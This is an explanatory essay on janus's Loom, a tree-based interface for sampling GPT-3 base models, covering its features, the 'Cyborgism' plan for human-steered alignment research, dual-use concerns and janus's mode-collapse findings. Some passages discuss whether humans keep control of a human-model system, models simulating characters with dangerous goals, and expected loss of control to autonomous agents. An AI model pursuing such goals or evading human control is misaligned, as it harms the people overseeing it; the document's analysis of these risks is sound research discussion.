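# Loom, janus's branching interface for language models, and its use in alignment research

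## How Loom works and where it came from

Loom is a program for writing text with a language model, the kind of AI system that continues whatever text a person gives it. Most such programs show one continuation at a time, but Loom generates several, keeps them all in a branching tree, and lets the person choose which to extend. The pseudonymous researcher janus built it around OpenAI's GPT-3 model and released the code in February 2021. *Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) proposed a way of speeding up alignment research based on Loom. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend.

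### Prediction, sampling and two kinds of model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The added text is called a completion. Because the draws are random, the same opening gives a different completion on almost every run, and one early draw can change everything after it.

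*First Cloth* (2026), a small story tree grown with the model GPT-4-base, records the probabilities behind one of these draws. At one fork in the story, which features a boy, an old woman and a loom, the model's five most likely next tokens were "working" at about 15%, "and" at 9%, "weaving" at 6%, "the" at 3.5% and "their" at 3%. Together they made up only about 36% of the probability. One completion began with "working". The other, from the same request, began with "as", which was not among the five, and became a tale in which the loom grows into a computer.

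The original GPT-3 was a base model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. An assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a base model too, but its developers then put it through post-training, in which, as *Preface to simulacra and simulators* describes it, they reward the model for acting out one stable, helpful character. This makes the model far more useful to most people but its output less varied. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example from janus's experiments in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022). Asked for a random number, an older GPT-3 gave different answers on different tries. InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback, put a 36% probability on 63 and gave that answer most of the time at the same randomness setting. More generally, *Investigating LLM Probability Concentration via Branching Factor* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates how many plausible next steps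 a model has at each point and finds that post-training cuts the number substantially.

There is little point in keeping eight completions in Loom if they are nearly the same. janus therefore works almost exclusively with base models, and names two from OpenAI, davinci and code-davinci-002.

### From AI Dungeon to Loom

janus first used GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. In older games of the kind a human author has written the scenes in advance. In AI Dungeon, as *2019: A.I. Dungeon* explains, a GPT model composed everything after the opening. The game was then the only public way to reach GPT-3, janus recalls in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, and janus soon spent hours a day on it. They dropped the format in which player and game take turns. Instead they let the model write mostly uninterrupted and stepped in to make a small edit or ask for another try.

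For the first month or two the results were chaotic, and historical simulations slid into surrealism, science fiction and horror. The personalities and period atmosphere that janus had set up at the start still tended to persist, partly because janus retried, cut short or rewrote any completion that spoiled them.

The retry button turned out to matter more than anything else in the game. GPT-3's first attempt was usually much worse than what it could produce with some luck, and each retry took about 15 seconds. There was also a storage problem. Often more than one completion deserved to be continued, and AI Dungeon did not support branching. janus saved the alternatives in linked Google documents, which multiplied too quickly, and then copied them by hand into a tree in a drawing app. Picking up an old branch still meant gathering text from several places. From this came three wishes, in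 order of priority:

- to generate many completions in a batch and see them side by side;
- to have every branch saved automatically in a tree, with a way of moving around in it;
- to edit the entire prompt, the text that the model is to continue, as one document.

janus's first attempt granted the first wish and the last. It was a web app that operated many AI Dungeon games at once through automated browsers and showed up to a dozen completions of the same text. The writing improved so sharply that janus at times nearly believed that AI Dungeon had switched to a stronger model. It had not. This is one person's impression of their own output, with no measurement behind it, but an improvement is what one would expect when a careful reader starts picking from twelve candidates.

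The name came from one of these stories, in which a character interrupted a fight scene to describe a "Loom of Time" that wove possible futures together. janus forked the story and nudged another character into asking about the Loom. In one of the later branches, GPT-3 produced an operating manual that described the interface and set out principles for its operators. janus says the manual could not have appeared without all the selecting that had pulled the story towards what was already on their mind, though they had not planned the manual or the plot that led to it.

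Then OpenAI gave janus access to the GPT-3 API, which lets programs send requests directly to the model. janus no longer needed the game and built Loom, this time with the tree. The project's public page on the code-sharing site GitHub dates from 12 February 2021, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), posted the same day, describes the interface, the idea behind it and some early lessons from testing it.

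### The multiverse comparison

"Language Models are Multiverse Generators", an essay on janus's blog, states the idea in its title, and Reynolds and McDonell make the same argument. The idea borrows from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which originated with the physicist Hugh Everett. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the outcome of a measurement. On Everett's view, every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe, and an observer in one branch sees a single history and takes it for the only one.

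In the comparison, the language model corresponds to the laws of physics. Given the same text, it computes the same probabilities, and chance enters only when a program samples a token. The text so far corresponds to the present state of the world, a completion to one history, and the full set of possible completions, weighted by probability, to the multiverse. Someone using an ordinary chat window is like an observer in one branch. They see one answer and can easily take it for the only one, although the model assigned substantial probability to many others.

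Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two ways a text can be open. Dynamic multiplicity means that several futures can follow from a given present, and interpretational multiplicity means that the present itself has several readings. Suppose a story begins with a woman burning a letter. She might be hiding an affair, destroying evidence, or just trying to keep warm. The text does not settle which, so a model continuing the story has to spread its probability over continuations that fit each reading. Once a completion mentions a detective, most of the other readings become unlikely in that branch.

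In a stranger case from Alexander's post, GPT-3 is writing a Victorian story and mistakenly has a character take out a cell phone. A human author who wrote this would probably be describing a dream or a simulation, so the model continues the story that way, and the characters begin to discuss the inconsistencies in their world. A person who chooses among completions is therefore choosing an interpretation of the text as well as a plot, and janus uses this by letting the model invent different background facts in different branches and keeping the branch with the right ones.

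One objection is that the multiverse comparison also fits a chess engine. Many moves are possible at each step, and the engine gives each one a score. A standard formula can turn those scores into probabilities, producing a huge branching structure. Yet nobody finds it profound to call the chess program Stockfish a multiverse generator. Perhaps the comparison impresses people only when the branches are made of prose, because readers are good at finding meaning in prose.

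Much of the objection is right. Any process that picks repeatedly from weighted options branches, so branching cannot explain why GPT-3's text is any good. The second kind of openness, in which several presents are possible, answers the objection only in part. It separates fiction from chess, where the position is fully specified, but a poker solver also has to account for cards it cannot see. Fiction differs from poker only in degree, in that the possible hidden hands form a fixed list, while nobody could list all the situations compatible with a paragraph of fiction.

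The analogy to quantum physics is inexact in other ways too. In the many-worlds interpretation, all the branches exist, whereas a language model's branches exist only once someone computes them. *Exploring the multiverse of large language models* points out that the model supplies only the probabilities. A separate sampling rule picks the token. Users can change that rule, for instance to make unlikely tokens more or less common, but nobody can make such a change to quantum mechanics.

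The multiverse comparison works better as a guide to design. If a model's output is a distribution, a window that shows one sample and discards the rest is a poor way to examine it. *Preface to simulacra and simulators* credits the multiverse idea with helping to inspire Loom, and the program's features follow fairly directly from that idea.

### What the program does

Loom organizes text as a tree of nodes. Each node is one piece of text, written by a person or the model, and a path of nodes from the root makes a branch that reads as continuous prose. The project's documentation, *loom*, by the GitHub account socketteer, describes two main views. Read mode shows a single branch as a page of text, with a small map of the tree for navigation. Tree view shows the nodes and their connections, and lets the user collapse parts of the tree, edit a node in place or move it to another parent.

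The user can go to any node and request some number of completions. Loom sends the model the text of the branch up to that point and attaches each completion as a child node. The user reads the completions, moves to one, and generates again from there, while the others stay in the tree. Bookmarks, chapters, a record of visited nodes and a search function keep a large tree usable. Loom saves the tree as a file, which the user can later combine with other trees.

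Loom lets the user split and merge nodes. Splitting is useful because a completion usually goes wrong partway through rather than at the very end. If the first two sentences are good and the third is bad, the user can split the node after the second and generate new children there. Merging joins a node to its parent or its children when the division is no longer useful. The user can also save an edited passage as a sibling of the original, which keeps both versions.

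A model can take in only so much text at once, and a long branch soon exceeds that limit. Loom's memory feature lets the user attach hidden text to a node, such as who the characters are or what happened two hundred pages ago. This text goes to the model along with the story but does not appear in it. Each node has its own memory setting, so two branches of one story can have different memories.

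The block view, which the program calls the block multiverse, shows the probabilities of possible continuations, not just the completions the program has drawn. The user clicks a button labelled "Wavefunction" to open a side panel, types a prompt, and clicks "Propagate". Loom then plots possible next tokens as blocks sized by probability, and beyond each block it plots the tokens that could follow. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In the *First Cloth* fork, "working" has a probability of 15%, so a token with an even chance of following it would take up under 8% of the plot. A few steps further on, the blocks would be too thin to read. Clicking a block zooms in on it. Loom treats that token as given and enlarges its block to fill the panel. For "working", this means dividing the probabilities inside the block by 15%, so the token that took up under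 8% of the plot now takes up half. The documentation uses the physics term "renormalize" for this. The user can then propagate from the new starting point. They can also type in their own continuation, and Loom colours its blocks black to show the probability the model assigned to each word.

Probabilities can also decide where a tree should branch. Reynolds and McDonell describe adaptive branching, in which the program takes possible next tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, then opens one branch for each. This avoids the wasted effort of the simpler method, which requests the same number of completions at regular intervals even where the model has only one sensible way to continue. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first two add up to 0.8 and the third brings the total to 0.95, so the program opens three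 branches and ignores the last token. If one token has a probability of 0.99, it passes the threshold alone and the text continues without branching.

The method works less well when probability is spread over many tokens. In *First Cloth* the top five tokens total only 36%, and every other token is below 3%, so a threshold of 0.9 would take at least 25 branches for a single word. Anyone who uses the method on a base model will want to cap the number of branches.

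### Steering by choosing

janus describes their own procedure as manual, repeated rejection sampling. They generate a batch of completions, pick one, go a little way down it, and generate again. The size of the batch depends on how quickly something satisfactory turns up. The average is under 5, but depending on the situation it can go above 100. The next branching point is usually no more than a paragraph away. janus writes little by hand, often just half a sentence or a single word, and does most of the steering by selection. The largest tree they made this way comes to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300.

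Choosing among completions is a stronger form of control than it sounds. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so picking one completion out of 8 supplies at most 3 bits. Ten picks in a row supply at most 30 bits and require generating 80 completions. A full tree with 8 branches at every step would contain 2^30, or about a billion, ten-step paths, and 30 bits is enough to single out one of them.

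By contrast, a user who asks for finished passages and keeps the best gets 8 passages, each ten steps long, for the same amount of generated text, and makes one choice between them, worth 3 bits. The difference comes from choosing early and often. Large batches bring rapidly diminishing returns. One choice from 100 completions supplies 6.6 bits, while two successive choices from 8 supply 6 bits and use only 16 completions. That fits janus's habit of using small batches and short steps, and saving big batches for places where nothing else works.

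The figure of 30 bits is an upper limit, because it assumes that all 8 completions differ in ways the reader cares about. When the model gives one token a 99% probability of coming next, there is a 92% chance that all 8 completions will begin with it. The reader also never sees most of the billion paths. The best paragraph now may lead to dull text later, which is one good reason to keep the rejected branches.

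The same calculation explains why a single typed word can influence the text so much. In *First Cloth* the model gave "as" a probability below 3%, so a person who typed that word instead of waiting for it would have supplied more than 5 bits, compared with at most 3 bits for a choice among 8 completions. The calculation also explains why janus found early on that they could control any feature of the text they liked, but only so many at a time for a given amount of interaction.

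It is unclear whether other people can work this way. Reynolds and McDonell tested the interface as they developed it, but they present what they learned only as early insights, which leaves open whether anyone wrote better with it. They observe that when generating text is easy and editing it is awkward, users become passive, pressing the button repeatedly and adding nothing of their own. janus also types very little, but rejects most of what the model produces. A user who always accepts the first completion supplies no bits of information, so the story depends only on the model's probabilities and chance.

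## The case for Loom as an aid to researchers' thinking

In February 2023, two years after janus released Loom, Nicholas Kees and janus used it as the model for the plan they set out in *Cyborgism*. Several people at Conjecture, an alignment research company, helped develop the ideas, especially Connor Leahy, who coined the word "cyborgism", and Daniel Clothiaux. Conjecture also hosted its own version of Loom, called Bonsai, which seems to have been an internal tool. A reader who asked in the comments where to find it got no link.

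OpenAI had recently published a plan in which AI systems would do much of the alignment research while people mostly supervised. Kees and janus wanted an alternative. They expected humanity to eventually lose control of its future to one or more autonomous agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. Autonomous agents are AI systems that choose their actions to reach a goal with little human help. Kees and janus therefore thought any use of AI in research had to get as much useful thinking as possible out of existing models without bringing dangerous agents closer. They thought AI research assistants did badly at both.

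### The argument against AI research assistants

An assistant that takes over part of a researcher's job has to pursue a goal, and base models like the original GPT-3 did not. Given a question, a base model continues the document, and plausible continuations include a correct answer but also a second question from the same exam. An assistant also has to follow a long argument. GPT-3 could process only a limited amount of text at once, and its own mistakes became part of that text, so one wrong answer made further wrong answers more likely.

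Another issue is what Kees and janus call grounding. A base model has no access even to today's date unless someone puts it in the prompt. Finally, an assistant has to be reliable, but GPT-3's output varied a great deal and tended to get stranger as it went on, because each odd sentence took the text further from anything in the training data.

Developers can repair these faults, partly through post-training. But an autonomous agent needs the same goal-directedness, coherence, grounding and robustness, so Kees and janus argue in *Cyborgism* that each repair brings developers closer to building one. Before the repairs, an assistant is useful only for narrow tasks. By the time it is useful enough to transform research, somebody can probably build a dangerous agent from the same parts.

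They apply the same reasoning to two kinds of AI that might seem safer: a "genie", which carries out an order and then waits for the next, and an "oracle", which only answers questions. A good genie needs nearly all of an agent's skills. A good oracle needs most of them too, because it has to break a question into parts, keep track of those parts and check the result against the real world.

This argument works better against building assistants than against using them. OpenAI was already making the repairs for commercial reasons, and an alignment researcher who uses the finished product adds little to the danger. Kees and janus concede in a footnote that post-trained models will probably remain useful. They complain that nearly everyone was thinking about assistants and neglecting what else a language model could do.

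### A person supplies the direction

Kees and janus propose leaving the base model as it is and having a person supply what it lacks. janus calls such a model a simulator, because it can continue any kind of text or write as any character without having goals of its own. With a person in charge, the model's faults become useful. Because it has no goal, it will continue any line of thought, and a small change to the prompt can send it in a quite different direction. It can also start afresh on a problem whenever the user replaces the text, which is very hard for a researcher stuck in one way of thinking. And because it isn't tied to one situation, it can reason from impossible premises or write as a critic who rejects the whole project.

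Even a language model's unreliability helps a researcher who is looking for ideas. The researcher wants the best completion and can discard the rest, whereas a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people has to worry about its worst answers. If each completion has a 5% chance of being useful, a batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one useful completion, and a batch of 50 has a 92% chance. This assumes that the completions really differ, and that the reader can recognise a good one with less effort than it would take to think of it unaided.

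Kees and janus use "cyborg" for a person and a model working together, with only the person's preferences steering the work. Loom was their "prototypical example" of a tool for this. By choosing which completions to extend, the user gives the model's text a goal and coherence. Kees and janus compare the process to brainstorming, where people first produce ideas without judging them and then cut most of them, except that in Loom the model produces the ideas for the person to cut. The other main claim for Loom's value is that using it teaches people how the model behaves.

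One of the plan's two parts was to build more tools like Loom, without changing the models in ways that would make them less like simulators. Loom could already colour each token by its probability. Kees and janus suggested also showing how quickly the model reached its prediction. A language model computes in layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from the middle layers. If the provisional prediction already matches the final one, the prediction was probably easy.

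The other part was to train alignment researchers to use these tools on real problems. They might ask a model to connect a problem they were stuck on with a similar one in another field, or to restate a formal argument for people who know less mathematics.

The post labels some of its longer-term ideas extremely speculative. These include adapting a model to one person by training it on records of their work with it, letting people share these personal models, and adding signals from brain activity to the prompt. The personal models are hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. A record of someone choosing among completions shows how that person steers the model, and a developer could use it to train a model to do the choosing. Kees and janus warn against that temptation elsewhere in the post.

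The LessWrong moderator who picked the post for promotion liked the plan for a different reason. The moderator thought that a proposal to build an AI that solves alignment makes the hard part of the problem easy to overlook by leaving it to the AI, while people using a tool like a calculator or Loom know they still have to do that part themselves.

### What janus got out of it

Almost all the evidence for direct usefulness came from janus, whose appendix to *Cyborgism* lists what they had done with GPT. They used it to explore framings and new concepts, some of which went into an essay on simulators, and to turn outlines into drafts of forum posts. To get criticism, they wrote dialogues with simulated alignment researchers and generated comment sections for drafts no real reader had seen. According to janus, GPT was good at describing fairly coherent schemes for training AI with human or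 AI feedback, in the style of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

janus also had a running joke of answering a collaborator's idea by saying that GPT had already suggested it days, weeks or months earlier, which janus says was basically true. This is some evidence that GPT-3 could produce ideas that a human researcher would think worth raising. It is weaker than it sounds, because someone who generates thousands of pages will see a great many ideas, and we can't tell from the joke how many were any good. The joke may even count against Loom. If janus had an idea on file for months and it came up only when a person proposed it, then janus had enough ideas but lacked a way of knowing which ones to pursue.

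janus's own verdict is candid. GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, partly because it was too weak and partly because contributing to the field is difficult. It had not helped much with writing the simulators essay, and it was not strong enough for technical work such as formalising ideas. janus put far more weight on the indirect benefits, chiefly what long use had taught them about language models. They had also worked intensively with GPT-3 for only about six months before turning to other things.

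All of this comes from one exceptionally experienced user's report on an early model. Kees and janus acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and the first item on their list of ways the plan could fail is that none of it works. janus expected the next generation of models to be much more useful.

### How much faster research could go

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, sets a limit on what any such tool can achieve. One commenter on *Cyborgism* gave it in this form:

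S = 1/(1 − p)

Here p is the share of the work that the model can take over, and S is the greatest possible speed-up. If a job takes ten hours and the model does half of it instantly, five hours remain, so p = 0.5 gives S = 2. If the model does nine tenths, one hour remains, so p = 0.9 gives S = 10. A faster model cannot raise S, because the person's share still takes as long as before.

Another commenter thought the law was reason enough to prefer agents, which remove the slow human step. The commenter said they would be very surprised if cyborgism raised the rate of research by even 50%. A 50% gain means S = 1.5, or p = 1/3, so the commenter in effect doubted that the model could do a third of the work. That doubt was reasonable in 2023, given what janus had reported about GPT-3.

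Loom would also fall short of the limit, because somebody has to read what the model writes. Suppose the model does half of a ten-hour job, but reading and choosing among completions takes two hours. The researcher still has seven hours of work, so the speed-up is about 1.4 instead of 2. Reading time adds up quickly because every choice requires going through a whole batch of completions.

One commenter conceded that agents working alone would eventually win, but said nobody yet knew how far human-steered AI could go. That uncertainty is a reason to build the tools and find out, though it doesn't change the arithmetic.

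Kees and janus have a better answer. They agree that doing the same things faster would help only so much, but they hope for kinds of thinking that were impossible before. Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same job, so it does not apply to a job that nobody could do without the tool. But they had no clear example. Most of janus's list is brainstorming, drafting and criticism, which researchers already do.

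A tool's value also depends on which part of the work it speeds up. Suppose a researcher needs 30 working days to figure out which experiment would be informative and two days to program it. A tool that did the programming instantly would save two days out of 32, a speed-up of about 7%. People who build tools without having done the research can easily speed up the wrong step. janus had experienced the bottleneck that Loom was meant to remove, but that bottleneck was in writing stories.

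Producing ideas may not be the slow part of alignment research. A proposal with 100 yes-or-no choices has 2^100 possible versions, and random generation will almost never find one that satisfies many strict constraints. A language model does far better than random generation, but only to the extent that it has learned the constraints, and the same is true of the person choosing among its completions.

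Loom's completions can help researchers even when they don't solve anything. People tend to keep thinking in the direction they are already going, and an unexpected but relevant paragraph can prompt them to change direction, much as a conversation would, without taking up a colleague's time. Kees and janus list this among the uses they have in mind. The benefit seems real but probably modest, and fluent text may draw a researcher towards ideas that merely sound right.

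The plan does at least give the tools to alignment researchers, who are well placed to notice when a tool speeds up the wrong thing. Kees and janus warn that without quick feedback from users, they could spend all their time on tools that are mostly useless.

### Whether the person is really in control

The plan's claim to safety depends on the person doing all the steering. In the comments on *Cyborgism*, the AI researcher David Krueger raised what he considered the most fundamental objection, that we do not know how to tell whether someone retains control over the cyborg they become part of. The reply agreed that answering this question was critical, since keeping the human fully in control was the whole point, but did not answer it. Kees and janus list a formal account of agency as work still to be done, because they did not want to rely on researchers' good judgement alone.

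According to a later commenter who supported the plan, the claim that the human does the steering "captures an important truth" but, "stated unconditionally, is false". The model also steers the text within each completion. The user's choice among completions adds only a few bits of information, and the rest of the passage comes from the model. If all eight completions share a slant, choosing among them cannot remove it, though a user who notices the slant can type a correction.

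As an example of such a slant, another commenter imagined a model that states, without playing a role, that men are doctors and women are nurses. Kees and janus had argued that alignment researchers can ignore much of what OpenAI does to keep its models from producing embarrassing text, since researchers don't have to please the public. But this model would be wrong about the world as well as embarrassing, which is a serious fault in something meant to help people think.

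The model can also affect the user's state of mind. A commenter called Flipnash, who had worked in a similar way, described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game. In that state, remarks from generated characters could hurt, and a model given gloomy text would produce more of it. janus had experienced the same loss of boundary and had designed interfaces to cause it. They found that seeing several completions at once gave some protection, because each remark was plainly one of many the model might have produced, but text that felt true still affected them.

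Part of the disagreement is about the word "steering", which can mean pushing towards a goal or influencing where the text goes. A base model obviously does the second. If steering means pushing towards a goal, the claim that the human is in control holds up fairly well for a story tree. GPT-3 could write characters who pursued goals, but they could act only through text that the user chose to continue.

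One commenter said that Amdahl's law limits the damage as well as the benefit, since a cyborg that depends on a human cannot improve itself at machine speed. They thought a failure would look more like new goals emerging from the combination of person and machine than like a struggle between the two.

Influence matters as much as goals for the quality of the research. A study could measure it, for example by giving researchers the same question with and without Loom and checking whether the Loom users' answers had moved towards what the model usually writes, but Kees and janus had no such test.

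### Tools that help both sides

Kees and janus worried most about dual use, because a tool that helps alignment researchers think may help capabilities researchers just as much. They use "capabilities research" to mean work that makes AI systems more powerful and so brings dangerous agents closer. They had some hope that an aid to thinking might favour alignment, as alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, while capabilities research relies more on quick experiments and trial and error. But they did not count on it, since a field that has progressed by trial and error might gain a lot from better thinking.

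The project could also drift into capabilities research by itself. Kees and janus compare this to designing a missile. Engineers can improve its shape and aim, but unpredictable wind limits its accuracy until they install a computer that corrects its course in flight, so giving the missile a little goal-directed behaviour makes it much more accurate.

The equivalent for Loom would be software that picks the best completion. It would save the user a lot of reading, and Amdahl's law makes it more tempting because the human is the slow part of the process. But each choice the software takes over makes the whole system more like an agent.

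The mildest safeguards *Cyborgism* proposes are to avoid public demonstrations and tools that work straight out of the box. If those seem insufficient, the developers would keep important parts of the work closed and restrict access to new tools. *Cyborgism* also says they must be willing to abandon a line of work or shut down the whole project. Kees and janus recognized that the mild safeguards would become less effective as the tools improved.

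Loom's code had already been public since 2021, and the post itself advertised the program. When a reader who had tried Loom asked for a video demonstration, someone replied with a link to a video and a playlist, and said that the newer versions were proprietary or otherwise closed to the public.

The worry about dual use and the doubt about speed partly offset each other, because if Loom barely speeds up research, capabilities researchers also gain little from it. If it works well and everyone has it, alignment may still gain nothing. Suppose alignment needs another 12 years of work and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If a tool makes both kinds of research 20% faster, alignment work takes 10 years, but dangerous AI arrives in about 8.3. If only alignment researchers have the tool, alignment work finishes in 10 years, just as dangerous AI arrives. So Kees and janus needed tools that were either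 much more useful for alignment than for capabilities or available mainly to alignment researchers, and it was not clear in 2023 that Loom met either condition.

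## The case for Loom as a way to study language models

In *Cyborgism*, janus says that GPT-3 gave them little direct help with alignment research but a great deal of indirect help. Long use improved their understanding of how language models work and let them notice odd behaviour they would otherwise have missed. It also gave them practice in steering weak models, which they expected to be useful once models were strong enough to contribute to research.

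janus's main example of better understanding is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. janus wrote about the technique, and why it works, in 2020, about two years before most people recognized it. But other heavy users of GPT-3 had also spotted it early, presumably without Loom, which janus had not yet released. The example supports long use of language models more than it supports any particular program.

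People can learn things from using a model for a long time that tests miss, because a test fixes the questions and usually their wording. janus beat OpenAI's published results for GPT-3 on some simple tasks just by changing the prompt. To get a list of numbers sorted, for example, they made the prompt look like a demonstration of Python's sorting function. Such demonstrations normally show the right output, so a model that continues documents is more likely to produce it.

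### From long sessions to "Simulators"

The biggest product of this experience was "Simulators", an essay that janus posted in 2022. Alignment theory had mostly dealt with agents that each have their own goal, and GPT did not fit that description. In a story about a smuggler and a border guard, the same model writes both characters, and it will write either one failing. "Simulators" therefore distinguishes the model, called the simulator, from the characters and things in the text, called simulacra. As in the multiverse comparison, the model is like the laws of physics, which apply equally to a person with a plan and to a rock.

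From this, janus concludes that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. For example, a model that can predict a chess master's moves can also predict a beginner's. This matters for safety because a model with no goals of its own can still write a character with dangerous goals.

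janus recalls that they never sat down to choose the word "simulator". It came to them after many hours with GPT, because they were obviously running simulations. But the central observation did not require Loom. Soon after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, and "Simulators" quotes him. janus's contribution was to give the idea a vocabulary and work out its consequences.

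### What one session produced

"Language Ex Machina" shows what janus could get from a Loom session. The base model code-davinci-002 wrote nearly all of the essay. janus supplied a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the mark that opens a block quotation, then chose among completions and made occasional small edits. They steered the text toward some ideas they had in mind, which they had never seen in print but thought coherent enough to be worth finding.

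The essay starts soberly and gets steadily wilder. It describes a machine called Echo, which works just as a language model does. One passage compares how Echo writes to the time evolution operator, the rule in physics that carries a system from one moment to the next. "Simulators", which janus wrote later, relies on much the same comparison.

According to janus, generating the essay and its discarded branches helped them form and express many of the ideas in "Simulators". The newest idea to them was what the essay calls quantum poetics. Each random choice of word adds a detail that the earlier text did not determine, and these details accumulate into a rich world. janus had already thought this about GPT, but not about physics, where measurement outcomes would play the same role. They later found the idea in Seth Lloyd's book *Programming the Universe*. A reader pointed out that the randomness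 need not be genuine, since a computer's pseudo-random numbers would produce just as much variety.

The essay is not a reliable source of facts. It attributes invented quotations to famous thinkers, most of its links don't work, and it includes a fictional account of its own editing. One reader said it was curated babble, but still babble. janus replied that several people had found it among the most profound things they had ever read, and the reader answered that intelligent people have believed many crazy things.

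A fake quotation does little harm if janus only wanted ideas to think about and checked them by other means. The comparison with physics passes such a check, because a language model works by applying one rule repeatedly. It is harder to say how much the model contributed. janus told an admirer that most of the ideas were their own, or too similar to their own to be a coincidence, though they had written almost none of the words.

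### A real effect with the wrong cause

The best test of janus's claim to notice odd behaviour is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which they wrote while at Conjecture. Mode collapse is a drastic bias towards particular completions. janus found it in text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, the model almost always replied that there was no single answer. It often assigned its chosen token a probability above 99%. The base model, davinci, gave varied replies.

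The fixation on one random number that Alexander had described depended on the prompt's wording. One prompt made 97 the most likely number instead of 63, while davinci was only slightly biased towards 42. When janus said the number came from a fair die, text-davinci-002 was biased towards the highest one. A similar pattern appeared in fiction. When janus tried to generate a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the narrator kept walking out just as the plot was getting started.

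Perhaps post-training had simply made the model less random. Programs that sample from a model have a setting for this, the temperature T, which replaces each token's probability p with

p^(1/T)

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. janus found that a setting of 1.4 changed little and that 1.9 produced word salad.

An invented example shows how raising the temperature can bring in nonsense before it restores much useful variety. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, nine sensible alternatives have 0.1% each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.9, the sensible alternatives rise from 0.9% to only about 7% in total, while the nonsense rises to 63%.

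janus also edited the model's answer about bugs partway through and let it continue from there, always taking the most likely token. After one edit, the answer said that some people naively mistake shadows for substance. The model worked this into the text and then returned to its original final sentence, word for word. janus called such endings attractors and had not found comparable ones in the base model. Someone used to Loom would think of this experiment quite naturally, since it consists of changing a text at one point and comparing the branches.

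janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The explanation was plausible. Training on prediction rewards a model for spreading its probability over everything that might come next, whereas under RLHF it can do well by always giving the same safe answer.

But OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. janus announced the mistake 11 days later in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. They had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had corrected them. They apologized for spreading the error and removed RLHF from the original title.

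OpenAI then explained that it had actually trained the model to imitate human-written text and model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because those outputs came from a mix of earlier models whose training OpenAI did not describe.

In March 2023 another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried janus's prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had actually trained with RLHF. The fixation on 97 disappeared. The narrator walked out of the lawyer story in six of ten runs even with the base model davinci, though at a temperature of 0.3, which favours common endings. The post warned against drawing general conclusions from one model.

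A commenter was unconvinced because they had found that text-davinci-003 wrote more uniform poetry than its predecessor. They suspected that the post measured the wrong thing by looking at variety one token at a time. OpenAI had once trained a model so hard to be cheerful that all its stories ended up at a wedding party. Such a model could have many likely next tokens at every step and still tell the same story.

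Later work, including 2025 measurements by Yang, Li and Holtzman, supports janus's observation of the narrowing. *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that developers often train new models on ChatGPT's output, so even a model that has not gone through RLHF can produce similarly uniform text. janus noticed a real effect by using the model closely, but to find its cause they would have needed to know how OpenAI trained the model or to compare models trained in known ways.

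The narrowing also makes janus's skill at steering less useful, since it leaves little to choose between. janus expected the skill to carry over to stronger models because it did not depend on GPT-3's temporary weaknesses. But using it required access to base models, and OpenAI moved to withdraw one of them, code-davinci-002, in March 2023, a month after *Cyborgism* appeared.

### What a curated text can show

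In the mode-collapse work, janus could report probabilities, but a Loom session usually ends with a text that somebody has selected, which is much weaker evidence. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* quotes a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction in which Professor Quirrell explains magical books that contain many possible stories. The characters seem close to working out how GPT-3 is writing them. Alexander calls this a "rigged demo" because janus spent a long time generating branches and chose a favourite, and Alexander then quoted the best parts.

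A curated text shows that a model can produce something, but not how often it does. Suppose that in one completion out of a thousand, a character notices that they are living in a generated text. Someone who reads 3,000 completions has a 95% chance of finding at least one such passage. If they build a story on it, readers of the story won't see the rejected completions.

Selection also brings in the curator's own ideas. janus lists situational awareness, in which a model's text shows some grasp of its own circumstances, among the phenomena that long use revealed. They recall characters repeatedly working out that they were in a simulation. But the subject fascinated janus, and each time they extended a branch about it, they made further remarks about it more likely. A curator with a different interest might have got just as much text about that instead. Similarly, when "Language Ex Machina"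 agrees with janus's theory of language models, it provides no independent support, because janus was looking for text that agreed.

Some cases do not depend on steering. Alexander reports that GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence and then wrote that this was an example of text produced by a language model. This was probably because GPT-3's training data included discussions of its predecessor, GPT-2, getting stuck the same way.

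Loom keeps the rejected completions, so a user could try to count how often a behaviour occurs. But completions deep in a tree depend on earlier choices, so only those drawn from the same point make a fair sample. Janus's batches were also usually small. If a behaviour appears in none of 8 completions, its true rate could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 completions, the limit drops to 3%.

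### Letting software do the sampling

Software can draw samples of that size and measure the results. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change where a text ends up. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question and then went back through the answer one token at a time. At each point they tried up to ten tokens to which the model had given at least a 5% probability, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The chance of a given answer at that point is

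o = Σ p(w) × o(w)

where p(w) is the probability of the token w and o(w) is the chance of that answer once the model has written w.

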